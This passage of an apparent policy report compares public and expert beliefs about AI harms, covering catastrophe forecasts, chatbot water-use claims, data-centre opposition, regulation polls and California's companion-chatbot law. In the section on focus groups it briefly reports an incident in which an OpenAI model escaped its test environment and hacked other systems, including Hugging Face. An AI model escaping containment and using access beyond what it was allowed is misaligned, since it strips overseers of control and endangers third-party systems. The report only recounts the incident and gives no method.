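The groups may also have imagined different events. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and next most often from military systems. A member of the public who thought only of killer robots would give a lower figure than someone who also thought of a faulty control system at a power company. People could also disagree about what counts as "AI-driven", because investigators of a deadly blackout might blame the software, the engineers who installed it or the storm that set it off.

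Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe can also depend on how researchers ask for them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. If each chance were exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, and 10% if all 18 described the same catastrophe. This panel might therefore roughly agree with the one that gave 16%, or it might see about five times as much danger, even though the 16% includes much smaller accidents.

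### Benefits and jobs

Pew Research Center compared 1,013 experts with 5,410 American adults and found, among other differences, that the public was less hopeful about AI than the experts and less worried about a major accident. "Highly concerned" includes people who were extremely or very concerned.

| Answer | Public (%) | Experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years | 17 | 56 |
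| AI will benefit me personally | 24 | 76 |
| There will be fewer jobs overall | 64 | 39 |
| There will be fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33 | 62 |
| Highly concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information | 66 | 70 |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55 | 55 |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57 | 37 |

The gap on personal benefit could exist even if everyone's forecast is correct, because someone who builds AI systems for a living may well gain more from them than someone who answers phones for an insurance company.

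The jobs question does concern the same outcome for both groups. But 39% of the experts agreed with the majority of the public, so the answers are weak evidence that the public is mistaken. About three quarters of both groups also expected fewer jobs for cashiers, though the public was more likely than the experts to expect losses among musicians, teachers and doctors.

Truck driving is the exception, because the experts were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect job losses. No more than 26% of the public were unsure about any occupation, so even if every unsure person had expected fewer truck drivers, the share expecting losses would have been at most 59%, still below the experts' 62%. If the public were simply gloomy about AI and work, they would not have been less worried than the experts about one of the jobs most obviously exposed to driverless vehicles.

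The monthly panel found a similar gap in optimism about AI. In its eighth survey, from April and May 2026, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters, though the most optimistic group, were also the most likely to expect a serious accident.

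The panel's public sample may not be typical of Americans. In the panel, 42% of the public were positive about AI, compared with 17% in the 2024 survey, though experts gave almost the same answer in both (56% and 57.5%). American opinion has not improved that much, since Pew Research Center found in 2026 that only 16% expected a positive effect on society. The surveys offered different answers to choose from, which may explain part of the gap. But the panel's members of the public may also be unusually comfortable with AI. If so, other Americans might give a higher probability of disaster than 35%.

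The public may have both low hopes for AI and a low estimate of the chance of disaster because it expects less powerful AI than experts do. Murphy and colleagues report that the median member of the public expected AI to assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, while the median expert expected 18%. The eighth survey asked when AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

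Experts connect faster AI progress with both more harm and more benefit. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that they also expected rapid progress to cut annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to 500,000 in 2050, compared with 1.65 million if progress is slow. Members of the public expected a smaller difference in the same direction.

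Forecasts of slow AI progress have so far been inaccurate. The public's median forecast was three hours for the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The experts' forecast was only slightly higher, at 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes three days before the survey closed, already exceeding the public's forecast.

These results concern what AI can do, so they do not directly show that the public underestimates the harm it will cause. A very capable system could also be very safe. But if the experts are right that rapid progress raises the risk, the public's 35% is more likely to be too low.

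### A bottle of water

Fears about AI's water use are more likely to be exaggerated. Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, and the power stations that supply their electricity use water too. Many people repeat the claim that every conversation with ChatGPT, or even every email it writes, uses up a bottle of drinking water.

The claim comes from research by Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*. They estimated that GPT-3, an earlier relative of the models in ChatGPT, consumed a 500-millilitre bottle of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length responses. They had no meter readings for individual responses, so they assumed an amount of energy per response and multiplied it by the water that each unit of energy required:

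water = energy × (cooling water + overhead × power-station water)

For an average American data centre, this gave 16.9 ml of water per response (0.004 kilowatt-hours × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.142) litres per kilowatt-hour), so a bottle would last for about 30 responses. Only 2.2 ml of the water evaporated at the data centre, and the rest evaporated at power stations.

As people repeated the claim, the amount of water stayed at roughly one bottle, but the number of responses it was said to cover fell from about 30 to one. In May 2023 the polling company Verasight cited 16 ounces (473 ml) per average conversation, which is right only if the average conversation has about 28 responses. In September 2024 *The Washington Post*, working with Shaolei Ren, one of the researchers behind the GPT-3 estimate, reported 519 ml for a single 100-word email written with GPT-4. *Fortune* and other outlets repeated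 that figure.

The newspaper's figure was based on the email using 140 watt-hours of energy, 35 times the earlier estimate for a GPT-3 response. In *I might have found the specific way*, Masley, a blogger who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, tried to work out where this number came from. Ren seems to have scaled up the energy use of a much smaller model by GPT-4's rumoured size. But GPT-4 reportedly used only part of its network for each word, and commercial data centres process many requests at once. Masley concludes that the figure was 50 to 250 times too high. This is one critic's reconstruction, but Ren has since called the estimate outdated and now suggests about 15 ml of water for an average response, including water used by power stations.

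AI companies have published much lower figures. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.000085 gallons, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). Google's researchers, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, put the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant at 0.26 ml. They also list a much higher figure from the French company Mistral. These numbers do not all count the same water:

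| Source | What it measures | Water counted | Millilitres |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Washington Post* | One 100-word GPT-4 email | Cooling and power stations | 519 |
| Mistral | One response of about 400 tokens (pieces of words) | Life-cycle assessment | 45 |
| Li and colleagues | One GPT-3 response | Cooling and power stations | 16.9 |
| Li and colleagues | One GPT-3 response | Cooling only | 2.2 |
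| OpenAI | Average ChatGPT query | Not stated | 0.32 |
| Google | Median Gemini text prompt | Cooling only | 0.26 |

Google's estimate of 0.26 ml of water per median prompt leaves out the water consumed by power stations. The median prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, and at the American average of 3.142 litres per kilowatt-hour, generating that electricity would consume about 0.75 ml. Adding the cooling water brings the total to about 1 ml, or 500 prompts per bottle. The newspaper's figure of 519 ml is roughly 500 times this total, compared with 2,000 times Google's published estimate. The original GPT-3 estimate is about 17 times the adjusted total.

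Google has an interest in reporting a low number, and its figure excludes the water used in training the model. A median also doesn't reflect the heaviest users, and a software agent that works for hours will use far more than a short text prompt. Still, even Mistral's 45 ml is less than a tenth of a bottle. Transformer's *We're getting the argument about AI's environmental impact all wrong* puts an average American household's direct water use at 400 litres a day. A thousand prompts at 1 ml each would add 0.25% to one day's use.

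### Small totals, large local demands

American data centres may use a modest share of the country's public water and still cause harm, because their demand falls on particular towns and on particular days. In *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, Han, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) estimate that these data centres could account for 0.6% to 1.1% of the water that public systems withdraw in 2030.

Data centres need most of their cooling water in the hottest weather. Their use on the busiest day is often six times the daily average, and sometimes more than ten times. Suppose a town can supply 10 million gallons a day and its residents need 8 million on the hottest day of the year. The town seems to have enough water for a data centre that averages half a million gallons a day. But if the data centre needs six times as much on that day, total demand reaches 11 million gallons, which is more than the town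 can supply.

Meeting a new data centre's request for 6 million gallons of water a day could have used up the entire spare supply of Newton County, Georgia. "We just don't have the water", a representative of the water authority said. Han and colleagues estimate that, if American data centres become no more efficient, the new water capacity they need by 2030 is worth between $7 billion and $58 billion. Agreements can make the companies pay, but pipes and treatment plants take years to build. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026), a review of the research, likewise concludes that the problem is the burden on individual communities, not the total volume used nationally.

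National and state averages can make local water problems look smaller than they are. Transformer objected to headlines about Texas data centres using 463 million gallons, because that total covered two years and came to a little over 600,000 gallons a day, while Texas homes used 2.3 billion gallons a day. That context is useful, but it compares data centres in central Texas with homes across the whole state. Readers would need figures for central Texas's own water supply to tell whether the region had a problem.

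A case in Chile involved both an exaggeration and a real problem. *Empire of AI*, by the journalist Karen Hao, said that a Google data centre planned near Santiago could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population consumed. According to WIRED (2025), Hao had misunderstood a unit, which made the figure about a thousand times too high. But the corrected figure was still more than all the residents used, in a country that had been in drought for nearly 15 years. Google dropped the project after a court told it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer.

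Secrecy makes such errors harder to catch. WIRED reports that an Oregon city fought a newspaper in court for months to avoid revealing how much water a Google data centre used, arguing that this was a trade secret. Google now publishes how much water its data centres use.

### What people believe about AI's water use

These printed mistakes show that the public is wrong only if people believed them, and surveys so far provide little evidence that they did. Verasight's *Most Americans don't realize ChatGPT conversations use water* (2023) reports a poll that asked 1,000 adults whether they were aware that an average ChatGPT conversation required "about 16 oz of water". About 10% said yes, 66% said no, and 25% had not heard of ChatGPT.

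The question stated the estimate as a fact, so it could not measure whether people had the right figure in mind. Someone who thought a conversation used a teaspoon of water would have to answer "no", as would someone who had never thought about it. The poll may also have spread the claim to 900 people who hadn't heard it. It took place more than a year before the newspaper article about emails.

*Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, describes a 2025 poll in which 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact. That figure covers electricity and emissions as well as water, and it measures concern rather than belief. A resident of Newton County and someone who refuses to write emails with ChatGPT could give the same answer for very different reasons.

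The strongest evidence that people overestimate the water used per prompt is therefore indirect. The bottle claim spread widely, and Masley lists articles that repeated it as late as February 2026. A better survey would ask people how many prompts use a litre of water, and what share of their own town's supply a planned data centre would need on the hottest day. Many people might greatly overestimate the water used per prompt but greatly underestimate the data centre's share of the town's supply.

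### Errors in both directions

The comparisons suggest that the public overestimates some AI harms and underestimates others. If negative coverage made people too pessimistic about AI in general, they should mostly overestimate the harms. People probably worry too much about the water used by a single prompt, and most American drivers fear robotaxis, which appear to crash less than human drivers do. But the public thinks a serious AI accident is much less likely than experts or superforecasters do, and is less likely than experts to expect job losses among truck drivers. In the German ratings by Brauner and colleagues, the public saw more risk than experts on average but slightly less in warfare.

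The public's exaggerations are easier to establish than its apparent underestimates. Once we know what people believe, we can check a claim about millilitres against measurements and a claim about crashes against the record. The apparent underestimates are judged against forecasts by experts and superforecasters, who have been wrong about AI before. Their known errors were mostly in expecting too little of AI, so those errors give no reason to think the public's even lower expectations are more accurate.

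The availability heuristic may explain why people seem to overestimate some AI risks and underestimate others, because a bottle of water is easier to picture than a failure that spreads through a power grid. None of these surveys tested this explanation. If it is right, more positive coverage of AI would reduce some excessive fears, but it could also make people less worried about accidents they already seem to underestimate.

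## How public concern about AI reaches policy

The argument's sixth premise is that democratic oversight suffers when the public has inaccurate beliefs about AI. This can happen only if those beliefs affect what officials do. In 2026 polls, large majorities of Americans said they wanted stricter rules on AI, but people who want such rules may not vote for candidates who promise them. Officials also use hearings, lobbyists and the news to learn what the public wants.

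### Majorities for more rules and slower AI

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 American adults each. The researchers asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In February and March, 65% answered "too little", and in June and July 68% did. In both surveys, 8% answered "too much".

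Majorities also say that AI is moving too fast. A Fox News poll found 59% in January, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% for February, and YouGov (2026) found 65% around the end of May. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64% for late September, from a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The table shows all published answers as percentages.

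| Pollster and date (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59 | 33 | 6 | – |
| Pew, February | 63 | 19 | 2 | 16 |
| YouGov, May–June | 65 | 22 | 1 | – |
| AP-NORC, September | 64 | 27 | 8 | – |

AP-NORC let people answer "too fast", "about right" or "too slow", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Pew also offered "not sure", which 16% chose, but the share answering "too fast" was almost the same in both polls. Unsure people seem to pick "about right" or "too slow" when they have to choose, so the majority answering "too fast" probably aren't guessing.

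AP-NORC's interviews began 16 days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off the wave of extinction stories. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was about the same as in late May, so the stories had no visible effect on this question, although comparing different pollsters could miss a change of a few points. Answers to other questions may have changed more. YouGov titled its report on an 18–21 September poll *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

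Support for regulation depends on which drawbacks the pollster mentions. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development, which is a minor drawback for people who already think AI is moving too fast. Napolitan News Service (2026) posed a harder choice in March by asking 1,000 registered voters which of two risks was bigger. In that poll, 43% were more worried about limited regulation, 33% were more worried about strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead, and 23% were not sure.

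Fear of catastrophe may matter less for this support than campaigners assume. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups the consultancy held in July and August. Participants in the first round supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The measures included safety tests by the Department of Energy and an emergency "kill switch". Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

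Before the second round, the researchers dropped their quotations from the heads of AI companies, which had not convinced conservatives. Instead, they described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident. Learning about it made catastrophe seem much more plausible to the participants, but people had supported the rules without it. Focus groups are small, however, and Engagious was looking for messages that would win support for such rules.

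### Wanting rules and voting on them

AI ranked far below several other issues in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% of the 1,119 adults in an October AP-NORC survey counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. These shares add up to 337%, so the average respondent named more than three of the five issues, which makes 35% a generous measure of AI's salience. Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports Pew's similar finding that 84% of registered voters considered the economy very important to their vote.

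PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about 40% of voters named the economy as the single most important issue facing the country and about 30% named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly 30% for AI, health care, immigration and everything else combined. The poll had about 80,000 participants in all 50 states, according to PBS News, so sampling error is very unlikely to have hidden a large group of voters who named AI.

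A candidate could therefore lose votes by siding with the majority. Suppose a district has 1,000 voters with the same views as Annenberg's summer respondents, so 680 want more regulation and 80 want less. Suppose also that only 2% of those who want more would switch candidates over the issue, but 20% of those who want less would, because many of them work for a company that builds data centres. A candidate who promises stricter rules then gains about 14 votes (680 × 0.02) and loses 16 (80 × 0.20). These switching rates are invented, but they cannot be ruled out using a poll that measures only what people want.

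### How attention rises and falls

Public attention to an issue tends to fade even when the problem remains. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. The problem exists and specialists worry about it, but the public pays little attention.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, who are also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
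3. People learn how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. They become discouraged, feel threatened or get bored, and a new issue takes over the news.
5. Attention stays low, with occasional revivals, but the agencies and laws that date from the second stage still exist.

Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through this cycle if it hurt a minority, if its causes benefited many other people, and if it was not exciting enough to hold an audience. Much of the harm from AI fits the first two conditions. For example, software that wrongly rejects some job applicants also saves employers time. But AI keeps producing exciting news, so attention may last longer than usual.

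Attention to AI had not clearly fallen by the summer of 2026. The share of Americans who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in Annenberg's first survey and 76% in the second, but the surveys were four months apart, which is too short to test a theory about cycles that can take years. The steady level of concern in Pew's surveys since 2023 doesn't contradict Downs's theory either, because people can stay worried about AI while thinking about it less often.

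If Downs is right, officials write most new rules in the second stage, soon after an alarming event. The rules may fit that event better than they fit the problem as a whole. They also have to last through the later stages, when companies still follow the issue but most voters have stopped.

### The parties move apart

In the past, Americans' views on AI differed little by party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* describes a 2025 paper whose lead author, Dror Walter, concluded that AI had not become a partisan issue, "at least not yet".

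From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center (2025). By June 2025 the two groups were about level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. A year later the figures were 49% and 56%, a gap that came almost entirely from rising concern among Democrats.

Democrats and Republicans differ more on other questions. In YouGov's poll from late May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly. In September, AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said so. Differences between the pollsters could explain some of the increase in the gap, but YouGov also found a large gap that month, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

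Who holds power may partly explain why Democrats have become more skeptical of AI. Donald Trump, who returned to the presidency in January 2025, has opposed slowing AI down, and 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of it, as Fortune reports. In a Pew survey from the spring of 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, according to The Next Web (2026). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that this reverses the earlier pattern. If Democrats have become more skeptical because they distrust the administration in charge of AI, the tone of AI news is not the main cause.

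Partisanship could make AI matter more in elections, because a party gains from campaigning on an issue where voters prefer it to its rival. Neither party has that advantage yet. Labow reports that in AP-NORC's September survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

### How officials learn what the public wants

Elections can convey public concern to officials even if few people vote on AI itself. In November 2025, voters in Georgia elected two Democrats to the commission that regulates the state's electricity companies. Each won more than 60% of the vote against a Republican incumbent, after campaigns about rising bills and the demands of data centres. Those voters may have been motivated by their bills, with very little concern about AI.

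The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies usually get their way on technical issues that voters ignore, but lose much of this advantage once voters start to pay attention. AI companies have prepared for both low and high public attention. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

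Legislators often don't know what their constituents think. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed people across New Mexico about a spending proposal, then sent a random half of the state's representatives the results for their districts. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (Butler and Nickerson, 2011) reports that those who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Few legislators have a local poll on AI. Some may judge public opinion by the news instead, in which case a month of alarming stories could change their votes even if public opinion stayed the same.

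Journalists can also influence policy without public pressure. For *Media and Agenda Setting* (1983), Fay Lomax Cook and colleagues learned in advance that NBC would broadcast an investigation into fraud in home health care. They randomly assigned people in Chicago to watch it or another programme, and interviewed officials before and after the broadcast. Viewers and officials both came to see the problem as more important. But the policy changes that followed came from the journalists' work with Senate staff, who had planned hearings before the broadcast, rather than from public anger.

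### Data centres

In Annenberg's surveys of Americans, opposition to local data centres grew faster in 2026 than any other opinion measured. The share who opposed "the construction of new data centers in your area" rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. Most participants answered both surveys, and their answers moved by about the same amount, so a change in who was surveyed cannot explain the rise. Opposition grew by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

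Growing fear of AI cannot explain the rise in opposition to data centres either. Over the same four months, the share of people who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Even among heavy users of AI, 60% opposed a data centre nearby.

Quinnipiac found even more opposition in September, when 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported one. Annenberg let people answer "neither", and 25% did. Among those who took a side, the results were close, with 81% opposed in Annenberg's survey and 77% in Quinnipiac's.

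Electricity seems to be a large part of public concern about AI. In a poll that RealClearPolling reported in February, 29% said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern about AI and 24% said blackouts, compared with 21% for job losses. Gallup found in October that 30% of registered voters considered data centre construction extremely important to their midterm vote, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran, according to EconoTimes.

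A dispute in Tucson, Arizona, shows how local opposition can influence a government decision. In June 2025 Pima County's supervisors voted three to two to sell and rezone 290 acres outside the city for a data centre complex called Project Blue. Officials had signed non-disclosure agreements, so residents did not know which company would use the complex. In July the local news site Arizona Luminaria reported that it was Amazon's cloud computing business.

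Hundreds of people came to public meetings to object to the secrecy, the electricity the complex would need and, above all, its use of water in a desert. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, promised to build an 18-mile pipeline to cool the computers with treated wastewater, but most of the audience was not persuaded. On 6 August 2025 the mayor and city council voted unanimously against annexing the site, a step that would have connected it to the city's water system.

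The council's vote addressed the complaint about water fairly well, since a data centre's peak demand falls on one local system, whatever its share of national water use. It did less about the other complaints. Beale switched to a design with air cooling, which needs much less water but more electricity, and planned to build outside the city's control. State regulators approved its power contract that December. Residents had protected the city's water supply, but the council had given up its chance to bargain over the rest of the project.

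News coverage helped the opponents mainly by revealing what officials had agreed to keep secret, so Tucson is a poor example of a public misled by negative news. A better example would be a town that rejected a data centre because residents believed that every email written with ChatGPT uses a bottle of water. To find one, researchers would need to check what residents said at hearings against the plans for the site.

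### A chatbot law in California

Companion chatbots are AI programs that act as a friend, partner or confidant. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024, and news organisations around the world reported the case. Three months later California state senator Steve Padilla introduced Senate Bill 243, and Garcia campaigned for it. In August 2025, while legislators were still working on the bill, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death. He had died by suicide that April after long conversations with ChatGPT.

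Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025. The law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must say at least every three hours that it is not human and suggest a break. The company must also take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images for minors. People harmed because a company broke the law can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is higher.

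The timing suggests that publicity mattered. The California legislature took no action in the eight months between Setzer's death and the lawsuit, and a bill appeared within three months of its filing. But the lawsuit also revealed what the chatbot had written to him, so legislators learned of a harm they had not known about. A careful legislator might have acted on the court papers even without the news coverage.

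The law addresses a real harm, but it might not have prevented the deaths that drew attention to it. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had urged Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, so referrals alone did not save him. The company also admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The reminders the law requires every three hours are aimed at such conversations, but nobody knows whether a teenager in distress would heed them. It is also debatable whether the law's definition of a companion chatbot covers a general assistant like ChatGPT.

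Legislators could not tell from two tragic cases how common the problem was. Two weeks after the signing, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The law therefore applies to far more conversations than anyone could have inferred from the news reports. The figure doesn't show that chatbots make anyone suicidal, since people with such thoughts may confide in whatever is available.

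An early version of the bill would have made companies report how often their chatbots were the first to bring up suicide, which would have helped to measure the harm, but legislators removed that requirement. From July 2027, companies must report how many crisis referrals they made. A high number could mean either that a chatbot is dangerous or that it is good at noticing distress.

Public alarm did not lead to the strictest rules proposed. On the day he signed Padilla's bill, Newsom vetoed another that would have kept minors from using companion chatbots unless the company could show that certain harms were not foreseeable. He objected that the bill could lead to a total ban on minors using the products.

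### The directive of June 2026

In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that closed on 10 June 2026, experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the U.S. government issued an export-control directive suspending all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models.

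Public opinion probably explains this decision less well than it explains the vote in Tucson. The executive branch can impose export controls without a vote in Congress or a public hearing. The order also doesn't match what most people say they want. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important goal for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, but slightly fewer than half said so of competing with China. To address the first two concerns, the order would have had to limit what the models could do for all users, including Americans, but it only restricted access by nationality.

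National security is the more likely motive. Trump says he opposes a slowdown because China would gain an advantage, and keeping powerful models away from foreigners fits that concern. It also fits a fear that foreign users would misuse the models for cyberattacks, though Americans, whom the directive did not restrict, could misuse them just as easily.

News coverage may still have contributed to the directive, since officials read it too and public unease could have made a drastic order easier to defend. But the large surge in extinction stories came three months later, so it cannot have caused the directive. Some forecasters who expected early restrictions pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back an earlier Mythos model as a sign that AI had become dangerous. Officials could have reached the same conclusion from the company or from their own tests. Internal memos from before 12 June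 would be the best evidence of their reasons, particularly if they cited test results or press reports.

### Separating coverage from harm

Serious harms usually attract both news coverage and new laws, so a law that follows a burst of stories wasn't necessarily caused by them. To test whether coverage affects policy, researchers need cases in which it varied for reasons unrelated to the harm. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg found many such cases among about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. The Olympics don't affect how severe a disaster abroad is, so the difference in relief must have come from the difference in coverage.

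Researchers could use the same method for AI. American states considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, which provides a large sample. Researchers could list lawsuits over similar injuries from chatbots, note which were filed during an election or a war, and count the bills legislators introduced in the following six months. If equally serious cases led to fewer bills when other news reduced their coverage, coverage affected policy. If the number of bills depended only on the severity of the injuries, legislators were responding to the harm or to the lawsuits themselves.

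Researchers could test whether local reporting affects decisions on data centres by comparing towns that still had a local newspaper when a data centre was proposed with towns that had lost theirs years earlier. The towns would need to have similar proposals and similar supplies of water and power. If the towns with a newspaper rejected more proposals, that would suggest that reporting made a difference. The researchers would then have to find out whether the reporting had misled residents or, as in Tucson, informed them.

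Evidence that news coverage influenced a policy would not by itself show that the policy was bad. The disaster victims who received relief presumably needed it, and the people who lost out were those whose disasters competed with the Olympics for news coverage. If AI policy follows the news in the same way, its worst mistakes may be neglecting harms that reporters never covered, such as those caused by a faulty benefits system whose victims have no lawyer or video evidence.

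## What democratic oversight needs from news and public debate

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would give more power to experts who are not easily swayed by public alarm, so that policy does not simply follow the news. His critics answer that public fears often express reasonable views about fairness and control, which a democracy should not ignore. The dispute began over chemicals and nuclear power, but it matters for the argument's last premise because it is about when a public belief that conflicts with expert opinion is a mistake.

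### Errors or values

In the late 1980s the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency compared its experts' views of health risks with the public's. The public's top five concerns included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents, industrial pollution of waterways and hazardous waste sites, none of which the experts ranked as high. The experts were more worried about two risks the public ranked lowest, indoor air pollution and radon (a radioactive gas that seeps into houses). The agency's spending seemed to follow the public's ranking.

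*The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001), a review of Paul Slovic's research, treats this as a warning, because money that a government spends on a small risk cannot prevent deaths from a large one. Sunstein largely supports a proposal by Stephen Breyer, then a Supreme Court justice, for a body of risk specialists who would move resources from small problems to large ones, though elected politicians could still overrule them. In a 2005 book with almost the same title, Sunstein called for politically insulated experts who would use cost-benefit analysis, which compares the monetary value of a rule's advantages and drawbacks.

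Slovic argues in *The Psychology of risk* that even counting deaths requires a choice of values. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in coal mines fell sharply per ton of coal but rose slightly per employee. A government that needed a certain amount of coal could say that the mines had become safer, while a union leader could say that they had become more dangerous. Death counts also leave out whether the victims accepted the risk, could control it or gained anything from it, so they treat a mountaineer's death the same as the death of a child who lived next to a chemical plant.

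Sunstein accepts that some deaths deserve extra attention, but doubts that such values explain most of the gap between experts and the public. Slovic's participants rated hazards for dread and control because researchers asked them to, so those ratings may not be the reasons for their fears. They ranked smoking 9th and marijuana 85th among 90 hazards, though people choose to use both. People may also overlook the benefits of something that frightens them. Parents in New York demanded that schools remove asbestos, which experts considered a small risk there. Many changed their minds when they learned that the schools would have to close for weeks, though their values had probably stayed the same.

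Values can also influence what people believe the facts to be. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argue in *Fear of Democracy* (2005) that people, including experts, form views of risk that fit their idea of a good society. For example, someone who distrusts big business will more readily believe that a chemical plant is dangerous. If so, cost-benefit analysis would remove people's values from the law along with their errors. Kahan and colleagues concede that this may be the best argument for cost-benefit analysis, since a country might be better off not fighting over whose way of life its safety rules endorse. But Kahan and Slovic insist in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006) that a commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing public views as faulty reasoning.

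The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) traces a later experiment to this dispute. Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of invented results. People who were good with numbers usually interpreted the table correctly when it was about a skin cream. When the same numbers were about a ban on concealed handguns, these people were much more likely to get the answer right if the correct answer suited their politics. Skilled reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee impartial judgement. However, the experiment tested members of the public, and regulators may have professional habits that protect them from this bias.

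Driverless cars are a good test of both positions, because the German public rated them much riskier than AI experts did. Suppose human drivers in a city have 200 crashes with serious injuries a year, and robotaxis could take over a tenth of the driving. If robotaxis had 85% fewer such crashes, as Waymo's researchers estimated for their own cars, 20 crashes would become 3. The city would then have 17 more serious crashes for each year it kept robotaxis out because of public fear. For Sunstein, this would be a strong reason to let them in.

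Slovic and Kahan could reply that a cyclist never agreed to share the road with an experimental vehicle, and that the company profits while the cyclist bears part of the risk. This is reasonable, but the cyclist never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either. Similarly, Sunstein thinks that whether a risk is "voluntary" depends mostly on how much people know about it and how hard it is to avoid.

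Researchers could test how much opposition to robotaxis comes from mistaken beliefs about how often they crash. They would ask people to estimate the crash rate, tell a random half the true rate, and then ask everyone whether the city should allow the cars. If 60% of those who weren't told the rate and 35% of those who were told opposed the cars, learning the true rate would have lowered opposition by 25 points. The remaining 35% might be concerned about consent or distrust figures that came from the company. Repeating the crash rate would address neither concern, but a city could respond to the first with a local vote and the second with an independent audit.

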